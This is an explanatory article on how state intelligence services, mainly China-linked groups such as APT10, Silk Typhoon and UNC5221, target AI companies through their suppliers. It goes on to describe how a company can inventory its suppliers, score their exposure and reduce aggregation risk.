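# How States Spy on AI Companies Through Their Suppliers, and How to Reduce the Risk

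## Why state intelligence services go after AI companies' suppliers

The companies that develop the most advanced AI systems depend on other firms for chips, servers, leased buildings, and the software that runs their email and accounts. They also hire outside workers to write and grade training data, and give unreleased models to outside testers. Each of these firms has to learn something about its customer to do its work. A server manufacturer knows how many machines a company has ordered and when they must arrive. An electricity utility knows how much power a new site will draw, and a law firm may know about an acquisition months before the public does. A foreign intelligence service can look for an AI company's plans at these firms, and may never need to break into the company's own network.

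Specialists put theft by states near the top of the industry's security problems. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important measure. The paper argues that AI developers face state threats that no company can handle alone. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm may profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations.

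### Basic terms

A *supplier* is any outside firm or person that sells goods, services or labour to an AI company. Contracts and news reports often say "vendor" or "third party" instead. A *sub-supplier* is a supplier's own supplier, such as the cloud company that stores a staffing agency's files. The AI company usually has no contract with its sub-suppliers and often could not name them.

A *state actor* is an intelligence service, or a group that works for or takes direction from one. The definition covers more than government employees because some hackers whom prosecutors and researchers link to states work for private companies.

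*Roadmap information* means facts about what a company will build or release, how, and when, such as a model's launch date, its training method, or the subjects in which the company has suddenly started buying training data. *Infrastructure information* means facts about the company's computing, including a site's location, size, hardware, network layout, power and cooling, and the ways to enter it in person or connect to it remotely.

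Collecting such facts differs from sabotage and from stealing model weights, which a state might also want to do. Sabotage means changing or breaking something, for instance by corrupting training data or tampering with a machine before delivery. Stealing model weights means copying the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the thief can run it without paying to train it. (Copying a model's abilities by querying it many times is a separate method that needs no supplier.) A company can keep its weights on a few closely watched machines, but it cannot hide a chip order from the chip maker. Victims tend to discover sabotage eventually because something stops working, while an intruder who only reads data can stay for a long time. An intruder may also be able to use the same access for all three purposes, so a defender who finds it will often not know which one the intruder intended.

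### What a state gains from the information

Much of the money spent on AI research goes to experiments that fail. If a state's laboratories are weighing several training methods and learn, from a data contractor's instructions to its workers, which one a leading foreign company has adopted, they can stop paying to test the others, though they still have to make the method work. If they also learn the release date, they know how long they have before the company's product comes out. Hardware has to arrive before training can start, so a state can also use chip orders to forecast fairly well how much computing power a company will have once the machines are running. CrowdStrike (2026), an American cybersecurity company, gives roughly this explanation for China-linked intrusions at technology firms, attributing them to interest in intellectual property and the Chinese government's aim of technological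 self-sufficiency.

A government can also use the information to make policy. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and both governments have reasons to want the customer lists and delivery schedules that chip suppliers hold. The US would like to know how chips get past the restrictions, while China would like to predict the next restriction and buy before it takes effect. There is fairly direct evidence that spies take an interest in this kind of policy. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in July and August 2025 a China-aligned group, TA415, wrote to specialists in trade, economic policy and US-China relations while posing as the chair of the US congressional committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council. Proofpoint, the email-security company that tracked the group, thought it was likely gathering intelligence.

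Attackers can also use information about a company's infrastructure to prepare their next intrusion. An attacker who knows which firewall a company runs, which firm maintains it and who the administrators are has already done much of the work of breaking in. Google's researchers gave this as one explanation for a 2025 campaign against software and legal firms, described below. They said the intruders could use what they took to find new flaws in widely used products, and could go through the firms to reach their customers.

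Analysts infer all of these motives from what intruders took and the people they wrote to. The evidence that intruders are interested in technology policy is currently more specific than the evidence that they are interested in any AI company's purchase orders.

### Why the route runs through suppliers

The simplest reason is that suppliers tend to have weaker defences. A large AI developer can afford a security team that monitors its network day and night, but a staffing agency or cooling installer usually cannot, even though it may hold the floor plan of the developer's data centre.

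Suppliers also have trusted connections to their customers' systems. A firm that maintains a customer's computers needs accounts on them, and a supplier's program that exchanges data with a customer's systems uses an API key, a string of characters that shows the program is authorized to connect. A spy who uses a stolen key is hard for the customer's security software to distinguish from the supplier.

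Some suppliers also keep many customers' secrets in one place, so a single break-in can yield far more than an attack on one customer. When the US Justice Department charged two alleged Chinese hackers in 2018, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein called the case significant because they had allegedly attacked firms that other companies trust to store and process their information (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, 2018). CrowdStrike lists access to "downstream customer environments", meaning the networks of the victim's own customers, among the aims of China-linked groups.

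Finally, the AI company may never learn of the theft, because the spies copy the files from a machine that the company does not own and cannot monitor. It finds out only if the supplier notices and then chooses, or has a duty, to tell it.

Spying through a supplier also has drawbacks. A supplier knows only about its own work for the AI company, and its information may be out of date. The spies may also have to separate the company's files from those of hundreds of other customers. A state service with patience and staff can handle these difficulties more easily than a criminal who needs money quickly.

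### Three campaigns against suppliers

Three campaigns that investigators linked to China show the method in use. Public accounts of them do not name an AI developer among the victims, so they are useful here as evidence of technique and persistence.

The oldest campaign began around 2014 and targeted managed service providers (MSPs), companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. In December 2018, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing two Chinese nationals, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, of belonging to the hacking group APT10. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the two men worked for a company in Tianjin, Huaying Haitai, and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors called the operation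 the "MSP Theft Campaign", but it is better known as Cloud Hopper, the name used in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Two hackers affiliated to Chinese state-backed APT10 accused of breaching U.S. military*.

According to prosecutors, the group installed malware on the providers' computers, disguised as ordinary parts of the operating system, and used it to steal administrators' passwords. It used those passwords to connect to the providers' clients. It then packed the files it wanted into encrypted archives and moved them through other computers, belonging to the provider or to other clients, before sending them out. A client that checked its own traffic might therefore have seen only data going to its provider. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a global financial institution, a biotechnology company and three telecommunications or consumer electronics companies.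 The breach of one provider with offices in New York exposed clients in 11 industries, including banking and mining.

Prosecutors said the same group, APT10, had run an earlier campaign, starting in or about 2006, in which it attacked more than 45 technology companies, as well as US agencies, directly and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. Accounts of the case sometimes include that figure without separating the two campaigns. The group also allegedly entered computers at firms involved in making processors, though prosecutors did not list those firms among the victims that had data stolen. If the allegations are right, APT10 already knew how to break into technology companies and still found it worthwhile, about eight years later, to go through their service providers. The charges remain accusations, and the department stressed that the defendants are presumed innocent.

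In March 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported that Silk Typhoon, which it describes as a Chinese state espionage group, had started breaking into organisations through common IT products and the firms behind them. Since late 2024 the group had used stolen API keys and passwords to enter the systems of suppliers' customers. The keys and passwords came from companies that make cloud applications, manage data in the cloud, or sell privileged access management software, which stores and hands out administrators' passwords. Once inside the customers' systems, the group collected data, created new accounts and deleted the logs of its activity. It looked for material on US government policy, law enforcement investigations and other subjects of interest to China. The customers it broke into were mostly state and local governments and IT companies.

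Claims Journal (2025) repeated an earlier Bloomberg report that Silk Typhoon was also behind the December 2024 intrusion at the US Treasury, which compromised more than 400 computers. According to Microsoft, the group partly works by opportunity, scanning the internet for machines with known weaknesses and moving quickly when it finds one. A small supplier may therefore become a victim because it was late with an update, and the intruders may discover only afterwards that it has an interesting customer.

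The third case, BRICKSTORM, is named after a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a machine at will. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) described intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. The victims were mostly law firms, outsourcing companies, technology companies and providers of internet-based software. Google attributed the activity to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related clusters, all "suspected" to have links to China.

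The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, largely because they put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. These systems can't run ordinary security software, and few firms keep a proper inventory of them. The intruders read the mailboxes of selected people, including developers, system administrators and people whose work touched on Chinese economic or espionage interests. They also logged in to internal code stores with valid passwords and downloaded whole repositories. In several cases they removed the backdoor afterwards, and investigators found it only in old backups. In another case, they planted a copy after the victim had begun investigating and set it to stay inactive until a date months later.

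The average stay of 393 days was often longer than victims kept their logs, so Mandiant often could not establish how the intruders had got in. The missing logs presumably also limit what a victim can tell its customers about what it lost. In 393 days, a law firm could negotiate, sign and complete the purchase of a data centre site while intruders read its email throughout.

### The evidence on technology and AI companies

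The most quoted figures on who attacks the technology industry are three percentages from CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, which covers April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026. They measure different things.

| Share | Of what total | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| More than 58% | State-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector | China-linked groups |
| 47% | State-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group |
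| 65% | All hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector | Criminals |

In a hands-on-keyboard operation, a person works inside the victim's systems instead of leaving malware to run by itself. The shares of 58% and 47% add up to more than 100% because they refer to different totals. Criminals account for 65% of all hands-on-keyboard operations, so states account for at most 35%. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's 47% of the state operations is therefore at most about a sixth of all hands-on-keyboard operations.

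The North Korean figure is weak evidence about espionage. Members of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA apply for remote technology jobs under false identities, and their pay goes to the North Korean government. CrowdStrike judges that their main motive is money. However, a supplier that unknowingly hires one of them still gives a foreign state's worker a login.

CrowdStrike's three percentages don't separate AI developers from other technology firms, or suppliers from their customers. Its public summaries also don't give the number of intrusions behind the percentages, which are based on what CrowdStrike itself observed. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions.

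CrowdStrike infers in a blog post that, because China wants an advantage in important new technologies, AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". The company's June 9 press release (CrowdStrike, 2026) has a much bolder headline, that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build", but does not identify a single stolen AI capability. CrowdStrike also strengthened another claim in the press release. It wrote in the blog post that a China-linked group had tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American, but in the press release that the attempt "impacted" more than 340 American ones. Anyone who cites the report should keep the word "likely", as eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) does.

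Proofpoint has more specific evidence, on a much smaller scale. In May 2024 it described a Chinese-speaking group that had sent malware to fewer than ten people, all tied to one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). In the autumn of 2026, Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) described a China-aligned group, which the company calls TA419, that had impersonated well-known people in American AI policy.

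One of those identities was a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026, the group used it to email an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, with a subject line asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July 8, it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who had worked at the State Department (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). The emails invited recipients to join an AI policy committee or help with a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed. The first message was harmless, and the group sent a link to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, only after the target replied. The aim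 was to gain access to the targets' cloud accounts, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*).

Fewer than ten people received the emails. Proofpoint described them only as "experts working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy", as quoted in *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). The company concluded that the group was more interested in how the United States makes policy than in technology. Researchers found no confirmed break-in or loss of data, according to InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand account in Ukrainian. Although the headline of Greig's article refers to AI firms, the people it describes worked at universities, think tanks and law firms.

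The case involved the use of an AI company's name, with no sign that anyone had entered its systems. It is still relevant to suppliers, such as law firms, because staff who work for Anthropic expect emails from it every day, whereas a policy analyst may well be surprised to get one.

### Denials and the limits of attribution

China has long denied that it carries out cyberespionage, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Proofpoint's findings. The denial is weak evidence, because a government would deny spying whether or not it did it. The attributions also deserve some scrutiny.

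The labels differ in strength. "Chinese-speaking" describes a language. "China-aligned" and "suspected China-nexus" are judgements that the activity fits Chinese interests or has some tie to the country, but they don't identify who ordered it. The 2018 American indictment went furthest. It named two men, their employer and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, though its claims were allegations.

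Proofpoint based its attribution of TA419 on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets, all of which can mislead. Yoder and colleagues point out that many groups now use methods of mailbox theft that Google's analysts had earlier documented in connection with one group. Servers are also ambiguous. Microsoft found that Silk Typhoon hid behind a network of hijacked routers and other devices, and several groups may share a network of this kind. The choice of targets is perhaps the weakest evidence of the three. If analysts call a group Chinese partly because its victims match China's priorities, then the finding that Chinese groups pursue those priorities is partly circular.

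Working hours are similarly hard to tie to one place. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied virtual machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Coordinated Universal Time, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, but also in Taipei, Singapore and Perth.

Analysts do not always agree on which hackers belong to the same group. Some have used the names UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon for the same hackers, but Google does not currently consider them the same. Contractors make it even harder to tell who is behind an attack. *Tall Tales* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a China-linked group that seemed to do nothing except break into email accounts, and suggests that this narrow task "may indicate a specific contract". A contractor might also keep a copy of what it steals or sell it to someone else, in which case the theft is only partly state espionage.

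The record as a whole is also biased. Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and Proofpoint are all American companies that sell security products, and they see mainly what happens to their own customers. Their reports mostly describe groups linked to China and North Korea, which is good evidence that those groups attack suppliers but poor evidence of how often other states do the same.

Most of the published leaks from AI companies' suppliers were caused by criminals or accidents, including the breaches at Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data, and at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Such leaks are still relevant to espionage because criminals often publish or sell what they steal. In the year covered by its report, CrowdStrike saw brokers advertise access to 277 technology companies, nearly 30% more than before, and saw extortion groups name 572 technology organisations on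 the websites where they threaten to release stolen files. One criminal group, Crimson Collective, claimed to have taken 570 gigabytes from 28,000 projects in a software company's private code repositories.

An intelligence service can download whatever criminal groups publish from a supplier and can bid under another name for what they sell. A criminal leak from a supplier is therefore good evidence of what a state could obtain about an AI company, but it does not show that any state did. A buyer who wanted the files for intelligence would have no reason to say so.

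## Listing the suppliers, what each one knows, and which matter most

A company cannot limit what a supplier learns if nobody on its security team knows that the supplier has the company's files. The team's first job is therefore to list the suppliers, record what each one knows, and decide which need attention first.

The standard American guide to this work is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Practitioners usually cite it as SP 800-161. Much of it deals with tampered equipment and interrupted deliveries, so an AI company worried about spying has to adapt it in several places.

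### Finding the suppliers

Procurement files are the obvious place to start, but they list only the firms the purchasing department dealt with. NIST advises organisations to include purchases made by charge card, and to look beyond computing products to any purchase that could put the confidentiality of their information at risk.

Payment records, including card statements and expense claims, show unreported suppliers, such as a consultant a research team hired for a week. Login records show which outsiders have accounts and which outside applications can read the company's email or files. The list often includes firms whose contracts ended long ago. Shipping papers and visitor logs show the hauliers, repair shops and installers that other suppliers brought in.

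Network records, which show where the company's computers send data, are the best way to find free services, which leave no payment records. These services are common. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the American telecommunications company Verizon, found that 67% of people who used AI services on work devices did so through non-corporate accounts, and that source code was the type of data employees most often sent to outside AI models. The figures cover organisations of all kinds, but sending data to outside AI services could be especially harmful for an AI developer, because the service may belong to a competitor.

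The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells organisations to identify manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, in guidance co-signed by the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The first attempt may well produce thousands of names. Most of them, such as the florist, can quickly go to the bottom of the list, but a caterer who delivers lunch for 300 people to an unmarked building knows where staff work and roughly how many there are.

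### What to record about each one

NIST's template for a supplier inventory has four entries for each direct supplier: the contract's identifier, a description of what the supplier provides, the project or system that uses it, and a criticality level. A company could fill in all four and still not know what the supplier knows about it, so an inventory meant to defend against espionage needs four more entries.

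The first is what the supplier holds. The entry should be specific enough to help whoever has to respond to a leak, such as "floor plans of the second site, with door codes" rather than "confidential information". The employee who works with the supplier should fill this in, because the purchasing department rarely knows what people have sent by email.

The list should also cover what each supplier can infer from the information it holds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends asking what other information someone could derive from an organisation's data. For example, a recruitment firm that receives twelve requests for specialists in liquid cooling can infer that the company is about to change its hardware.

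The inventory should also record the accounts, API keys, remote connections and building passes that give the supplier access. A maintenance firm may hold no documents but still be able to open every door in the building.

The last entry is the supplier's sub-suppliers. NIST's inventory covers only direct suppliers, although its method for ranking them extends to what it calls fourth and fifth parties. Looking further down the chain improves visibility, but the difficulty and cost rise exponentially, according to CompliancePoint's *NIST Releases Quick-Start Guide for Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*. A reasonable compromise is to ask every supplier to name who stores the company's files and who actually does the work, and to go further only for those ranked near the top.

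*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) sorts the parties behind an AI system by what they contribute (data, models, programs or infrastructure) and by role, such as creator, host or user. The scheme is meant for tracing the causes of faulty AI output, not for studying espionage, but it is useful here because it separates the firm that creates a dataset from the firm that stores it. The storage firm may not know that its files are part of a larger collection, and if it doesn't, it has no particular reason to guard them closely.

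A finished inventory would be very useful to a spy, because it shows which firms hold the company's secrets and which of those are easy to break into. The company should keep it on its own machines and let few people read it. A hosted purchasing service is a poor place for it, because the service's operator is one of the suppliers on the list.

### What each type of supplier learns

The table below lists what the main types of supplier usually learn through their work. A careful company can keep some of this information from them.

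| Supplier | Roadmap information | Infrastructure information |
|---|---|---|
| Data contractors | Subjects and skills the next model will cover; how the company grades answers | Little, apart from the tools their workers log in to |
| Model testers | Abilities and weaknesses of an unreleased model; its likely release window | How outsiders connect to the model |
| Hosted services (email, documents, chat, code storage) | Potentially anything staff write down | Network diagrams, passwords and keys that staff store there |
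| Chip and server makers | Size and timing of the next expansion | Number and type of machines; delivery addresses |
| Builders and utilities | Date when a site can start work | Location, floor plan, power, cooling, entrances |
| Law firms | Acquisitions, partnerships, unfiled patents | Leases, land purchases, power contracts |
| Recruitment firms | Teams the company is building; skills it lacks | Sites that need technicians; equipment named in job descriptions |
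| Public-relations firms | Launch dates, product names, prepared answers to awkward questions | Sites the company is about to announce |

These suppliers learn different things at different times. A chip maker hears about an expansion long before the machines run, but it learns almost nothing about the model that will use them. A public-relations firm may know the product's name and launch date, but perhaps only a few weeks ahead. A state that wants to forecast a company's computing power would therefore target the chip maker or the utility (a later section explains how analysts estimate capacity from power and site records). A state that wants to time its own announcement would learn more from the public-relations firm.

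Hosted services are the exception because they hold both kinds of information at every stage. An intruder would look at it even if the services' own employees never do.

### How harmless records combine

*Aggregation* means combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own to reach a harmful conclusion. In an invented example, a company called Halden plans to release a new model on 12 October, and three of its suppliers each hold one relevant record.

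An events agency has booked a studio with press seating for 12 October, under the project name Juniper. A staffing agency plans to train 60 customer-support workers on "Juniper, the new version of the assistant", but the start date is still blank. A cloud company has a reservation for extra machines to run models, starting on 11 October, with no project name.

None of these records reveals much on its own. The studio booking could be for a hiring event, since an outsider would not know what Juniper is. The training plan shows that a new version is coming, which everyone assumes anyway. The cloud reservation might be for a large new customer. But someone with all three can learn from the staffing agency's training plan that Juniper is a model, and from the events agency's studio booking that something called Juniper happens on 12 October. The cloud reservation makes it unlikely that the event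 is only a rehearsal, so the launch date is fairly certain weeks ahead.

If Halden asked the three suppliers whether they held anything sensitive, all three could truthfully say no. Questionnaires sent to suppliers one at a time will therefore miss this kind of exposure, which only Halden can see.

Checking every combination is impractical, because 40 suppliers can form 9,880 groups of three. It is easier to start from a secret, such as the launch date, and search the inventory for every record that bears on it. The company can then look for the cheapest way to break the link between those records. For Halden, that is giving each supplier a different project name. An analyst would then have only an unexplained event and an unexplained reservation a day apart. Halden could also start the cloud reservation a month early, but it would pay for a month of idle machines.

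This is a form of operations security, the practice of examining one's own activity for clues an adversary could piece together. NIST recommends it particularly for organisations whose business makes them attractive targets, but covers it in only a short paragraph.

### Deciding which facts deserve protection

NIST warns that organisations can increase their risk by sharing too much with suppliers, or make it hard for suppliers to work efficiently by sharing too little. If a company tries to hide everything, its staff will probably ignore the rules, so it has to choose what to keep secret.

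In most cases, how much it matters that a supplier knows a fact depends on how long the fact stays valuable and whether it is already public. The judgements below are rough, and each company would have to make its own.

| Fact | How long it stays valuable | Already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Until the launch | Rarely |
| Subjects of newly bought training data | Months, until the model's release shows what it can do | Rarely |
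| Training method | Until the company publishes it or others work it out | Sometimes in part |
| Location and power supply of a site | As long as the site runs | Often, through planning and utility filings |
| Network layout and entry routes | Until the company rebuilds them, which may take years | Rarely |

A company can find out what is already public by having an employee spend a few days searching the web, the planning registers and its own job advertisements. Binding a builder to secrecy about an address that anyone can find in a planning application would waste money. But the builder's drawings of the loading dock and the cable routes are worth protecting, because they stay useful to a spy for as long as the building stands.

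Short-lived facts, such as a launch date that will be worthless in three weeks, are harder to judge. A spy who starts today would probably get the date too late, but an intruder who is already reading a law firm's mailboxes, as in the BRICKSTORM cases, gets each new date as soon as someone sends it. The best protection for such facts may be to tell suppliers later. A public-relations firm that learns the date two weeks before the launch can leak it for only two weeks.

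It also matters whether the company could change the fact after a leak. It can replace passwords and, with some disruption, move a launch date. It cannot move a data centre or make a rival forget a training method, so prevention is the only useful defence for facts like these.

### Ranking the suppliers

NIST's tool for setting priorities is *criticality analysis*. An organisation identifies its most important processes, then the systems that support them, then the components and suppliers behind those systems. It also works in the other direction, taking one component and tracing what would happen to the organisation if that component were faulty, compromised or unavailable.

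NIST's definition of a critical process is poorly suited to espionage. It covers processes whose disruption or corruption would probably make the organisation's mission fail or suffer, but spies can steal information without disrupting anything. Under this definition, a chip maker ranks near the top of an AI company's list of suppliers and a public-relations firm near the bottom, because the company could carry on without the firm. NIST does count a loss of confidentiality as a form of harm, and it asks buyers to consider how sensitive the information each supplier can access is. An AI company can therefore keep most of the method but rank suppliers mainly by what a foreign intelligence service would learn from each one, and how easily.

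One workable version gives each supplier four scores from 1 to 5.

*Value* measures what the supplier holds and can infer. A supplier scores 1 if it has nothing a state would want, and 5 if it has information that would change a rival state's plans.

*Ease of reaching it* measures the supplier's defences, from 1 for strong defences to 5 for almost none. High scores will be common. Among third-party organisations whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), Verizon found that only 23% had fully fixed the problem. Weak passwords and wrongly set permissions lasted longer, with half still unfixed after almost eight months.

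*Foreign control* covers whether another government owns the supplier, influences it, or can legally compel it to hand over records. It is the first of five topics in NIST's short guide to checking suppliers before a purchase (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026). The others are the origin of products, resilience, basic security practices, and the supplier's own chain of suppliers. In NIST's draft of the guide, the headings under foreign control include ownership, key leadership, and foreign laws and policies. Foreign laws are easy to overlook when a supplier's owners are all domestic, but the supplier may still keep files in an office abroad, where a court or ministry can demand them.

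*Ease of replacement* runs from 1, for a supplier the company could not replace for years, to 5, for one it could replace within a month.

The exposure score is the value multiplied by the larger of the scores for access and foreign control. It uses the larger score because a state needs only one way in. If the company added the two scores together, a supplier with 4 and 3 would outrank one with 5 and 1, although the second gives a state an easier way in. Multiplying by value gives a low score to a badly defended supplier that has nothing worth stealing. When two suppliers tie, the one that is easier to replace ranks higher, because the company can reduce the same exposure at less cost.

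Here are five fictional suppliers of a fictional AI company. The last column shows roughly where each would rank if the company considered only disruption.

| Supplier | Yearly spending | Value | Ease of reaching | Foreign control | Ease of replacement | Exposure | Rank by disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa adviser | $60,000 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Data contractor | $40 million | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
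| Public-relations firm | $2 million | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Cooling installer | $15 million | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Chip maker | $2 billion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The visa adviser ranks first, although the company spends less on it than on any other supplier. The adviser has eight employees and helps foreign researchers get work permits. To show that a researcher has rare skills, it describes their work in detail, often including unpublished research. Its files therefore contain the names, passports, home addresses and current projects of many of the company's best scientists. The files are kept in a shared mailbox with one password. A manager who ranked suppliers by spending, or by how much the company depends on them, might never look at the visa adviser.

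The chip maker knows more than any other supplier on the list, but it ranks last because it protects that information well. The cooling installer's score comes from foreign control, because its parent company is in a country whose government can demand its records. The installer ties with the public-relations firm, but the firm ranks higher because the AI company could replace it much sooner than it could replace an installer halfway through work on a building.

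### Do the scores mean anything?

Critics of scoring have a good case. A score of 4 does not mean twice as much as a 2, so multiplying the scores has no strict mathematical meaning, and two assessors will often score the same supplier differently. A manager who sees "20" and "16" may mistake them for measurements.

A simple check is to change each score in turn by one point and see whether the order stays the same. In the example, the visa adviser stays first unless its value falls from 4 to 3, which lowers its exposure to 15 and puts the data contractor ahead. The order lower down is much less stable. One more point for ease of reaching would move the chip maker from last place to third. It makes sense to start with the visa adviser and the data contractor, and not to argue about the order of the other three.

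*The Federal Practitioners Guide to Supply Chain Risk Due Diligence* (2026), by Craft, a company that sells information about suppliers, goes further and argues that a score or letter grade is not a defensible decision. It argues that analysts should give decision-makers a recommendation, the reasons for it, and what would change it. For the visa adviser, the recommendation and its conditions might read: "Keep the firm only if it moves our files out of the shared mailbox and deletes each description once the permit arrives. Replace it within a month if it refuses, or at once if a foreign buyer acquires it."

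Craft is right about the decision, but a company with 600 suppliers will not write 600 good recommendations, so someone has to choose which suppliers get one. Scores are good enough for sorting a long list, and the company can then write proper recommendations for the first twenty or so. NIST gives another reason to keep scores. If assessors judge every supplier on the same factors and note their sources, the company can compare suppliers with each other and with their own past results. Unstructured opinions are harder to compare and are likely to favour the suppliers that people know and like.

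### The arithmetic of many suppliers

Even if every supplier is fairly safe, a long list of them is not. Suppose a company has *n* suppliers, each with the same chance *p* of leaking something in a given year, and that the leaks are independent, meaning that one makes another no more likely. The chance that a single supplier does not leak is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

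1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 3%, the chance is about 70% with 40 suppliers and about 31% with 12. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for the suppliers of AI companies. A company could make a rough estimate from its own history. If 40 suppliers reported four leaks over three years, that would be four in 120 supplier-years, or about 3% a year. The true figure would be higher, because some suppliers never notice leaks and others don't report them.

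By the formula, dropping 28 of the 40 suppliers lowers the overall chance from 70% to 31%. To get the same reduction while keeping all 40, the company would have to cut each one's yearly chance from 3% to about 0.9%. Dropping 28 suppliers may well be easier than persuading 40 to become three times as safe.

But the 12 that remain will probably take over some of the work of the other 28, and each will then know more. If Halden hired a single agency for both its launch event and its support staff, that agency would hold two of the three records that reveal the date. A shorter list also conflicts with NIST's advice to diversify the supply base for critical products, so that one failure does not stop the organisation. Buying servers from a second manufacturer protects the company if the first has a factory fire, but the second manufacturer then knows the company's plans too. The easiest suppliers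 to cut are therefore those that duplicate each other for no good reason, such as four transcription services that four teams chose separately.

### When suppliers fail together

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Many suppliers use the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them in the same week. Two staffing firms listed separately in the inventory may pass their work to the same data contractor, and a break-in there would expose the files of both. NIST similarly warns about direct suppliers that all depend on one fourth party. The breaches of managed service providers in the APT10 indictment are a similar case.

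If each supplier's total risk stays the same, a shared weakness lowers the chance of at least one leak. Suppose all 40 suppliers use the same file-transfer program, and each year there is a 2% chance that a flaw in it exposes every one of them. Each supplier also has a separate 1% chance of leaking through its own fault. The total for each supplier is still about 3%, but the chance of at least one leak is now 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^40, or about 34%, roughly half of what the simple formula gave.

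If its suppliers share a file-transfer program, Halden would have fewer bad years, but because of aggregation it could lose almost everything at once in a bad year. If leaks are independent, the chance that its events agency, staffing agency and cloud company all leak in the same year is 3% × 3% × 3%, or about 1 in 37,000. If they share the program, the chance is about 1 in 50. This is a strong reason to record the main software and sub-suppliers of each important supplier, even though the work is tedious. When news of a flaw breaks, the company can then see within minutes which suppliers are likely to have the problem.

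### What the measured figures show

The latest large count of breaches, by Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, in data from October 2024 to November 2025. A third party was involved in 48% of them, up from 30% in the previous report. The 30% was double the 15% of the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

The 48% is the share of breaches that involved a third party, so it shouldn't be used in the formula as *p*, the share of suppliers that leak. It would be the same whether one supplier in a thousand leaked each year or one in ten, as long as other breaches rose in proportion.

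The category is also broad. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that it includes cases where attackers exploit a flaw in a supplier's product that the victim runs on its own machines, break into a supplier that stores the victim's data, or break into a supplier and use its connection to enter the victim's network. Attackers can exploit a product flaw regardless of what the supplier knows about the victim, so only part of the 48% concerns leaks that an inventory of suppliers' knowledge would help with. The figure is still good evidence that breaches now very often involve third parties, and that the share that do has grown quickly.

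Verizon's figures on motive are more useful for ranking, because several of the industries it lists are ones that supply AI companies.

| Industry of the victim | Typical suppliers in it | Breaches with an espionage motive |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Electricity companies | 71% |
| Manufacturing | Chip and server makers | 15% |
| Construction | Data centre builders | 5% |
| Professional services | Law and public-relations firms | 5% |
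| Administrative services | Staffing agencies | None listed |

The figure for utilities is strikingly high, but it rests on 597 breaches, and the spies may have been interested in the power grid rather than in any customer. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries. The low figure for professional services is not very reassuring. Criminals who encrypt a law firm's files reveal the breach when they demand money, but spies who copy files keep quiet, so counts of known breaches probably understate espionage in every industry.

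### Keeping the list current

An inventory soon goes out of date, because teams sign up for new services, suppliers change their subcontractors, and firms get new owners. An old list may be worse than none, since managers will trust it. Many companies would review the list yearly, but that leaves plenty of time for a new supplier to receive sensitive files before anyone has assessed it.

NIST lets each organisation decide how often to repeat the review, but says that some events should prompt a new one, such as a change in the business or in a supplier's ownership. It suggests following public announcements of mergers and acquisitions. Changes of ownership deserve particular care because they can alter a supplier's foreign control score overnight, even when its staff, address and contract stay the same.

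The better way to keep the list current is to check it against the records used to build it. Once a month, a program can compare the list with the company's payments, outside logins and network traffic and report every supplier that is missing. The number missing also shows how out of date the list is. Three missing names mean the list is in good order, but if there are ninety, managers should stop relying on the ranking until someone has updated the list.

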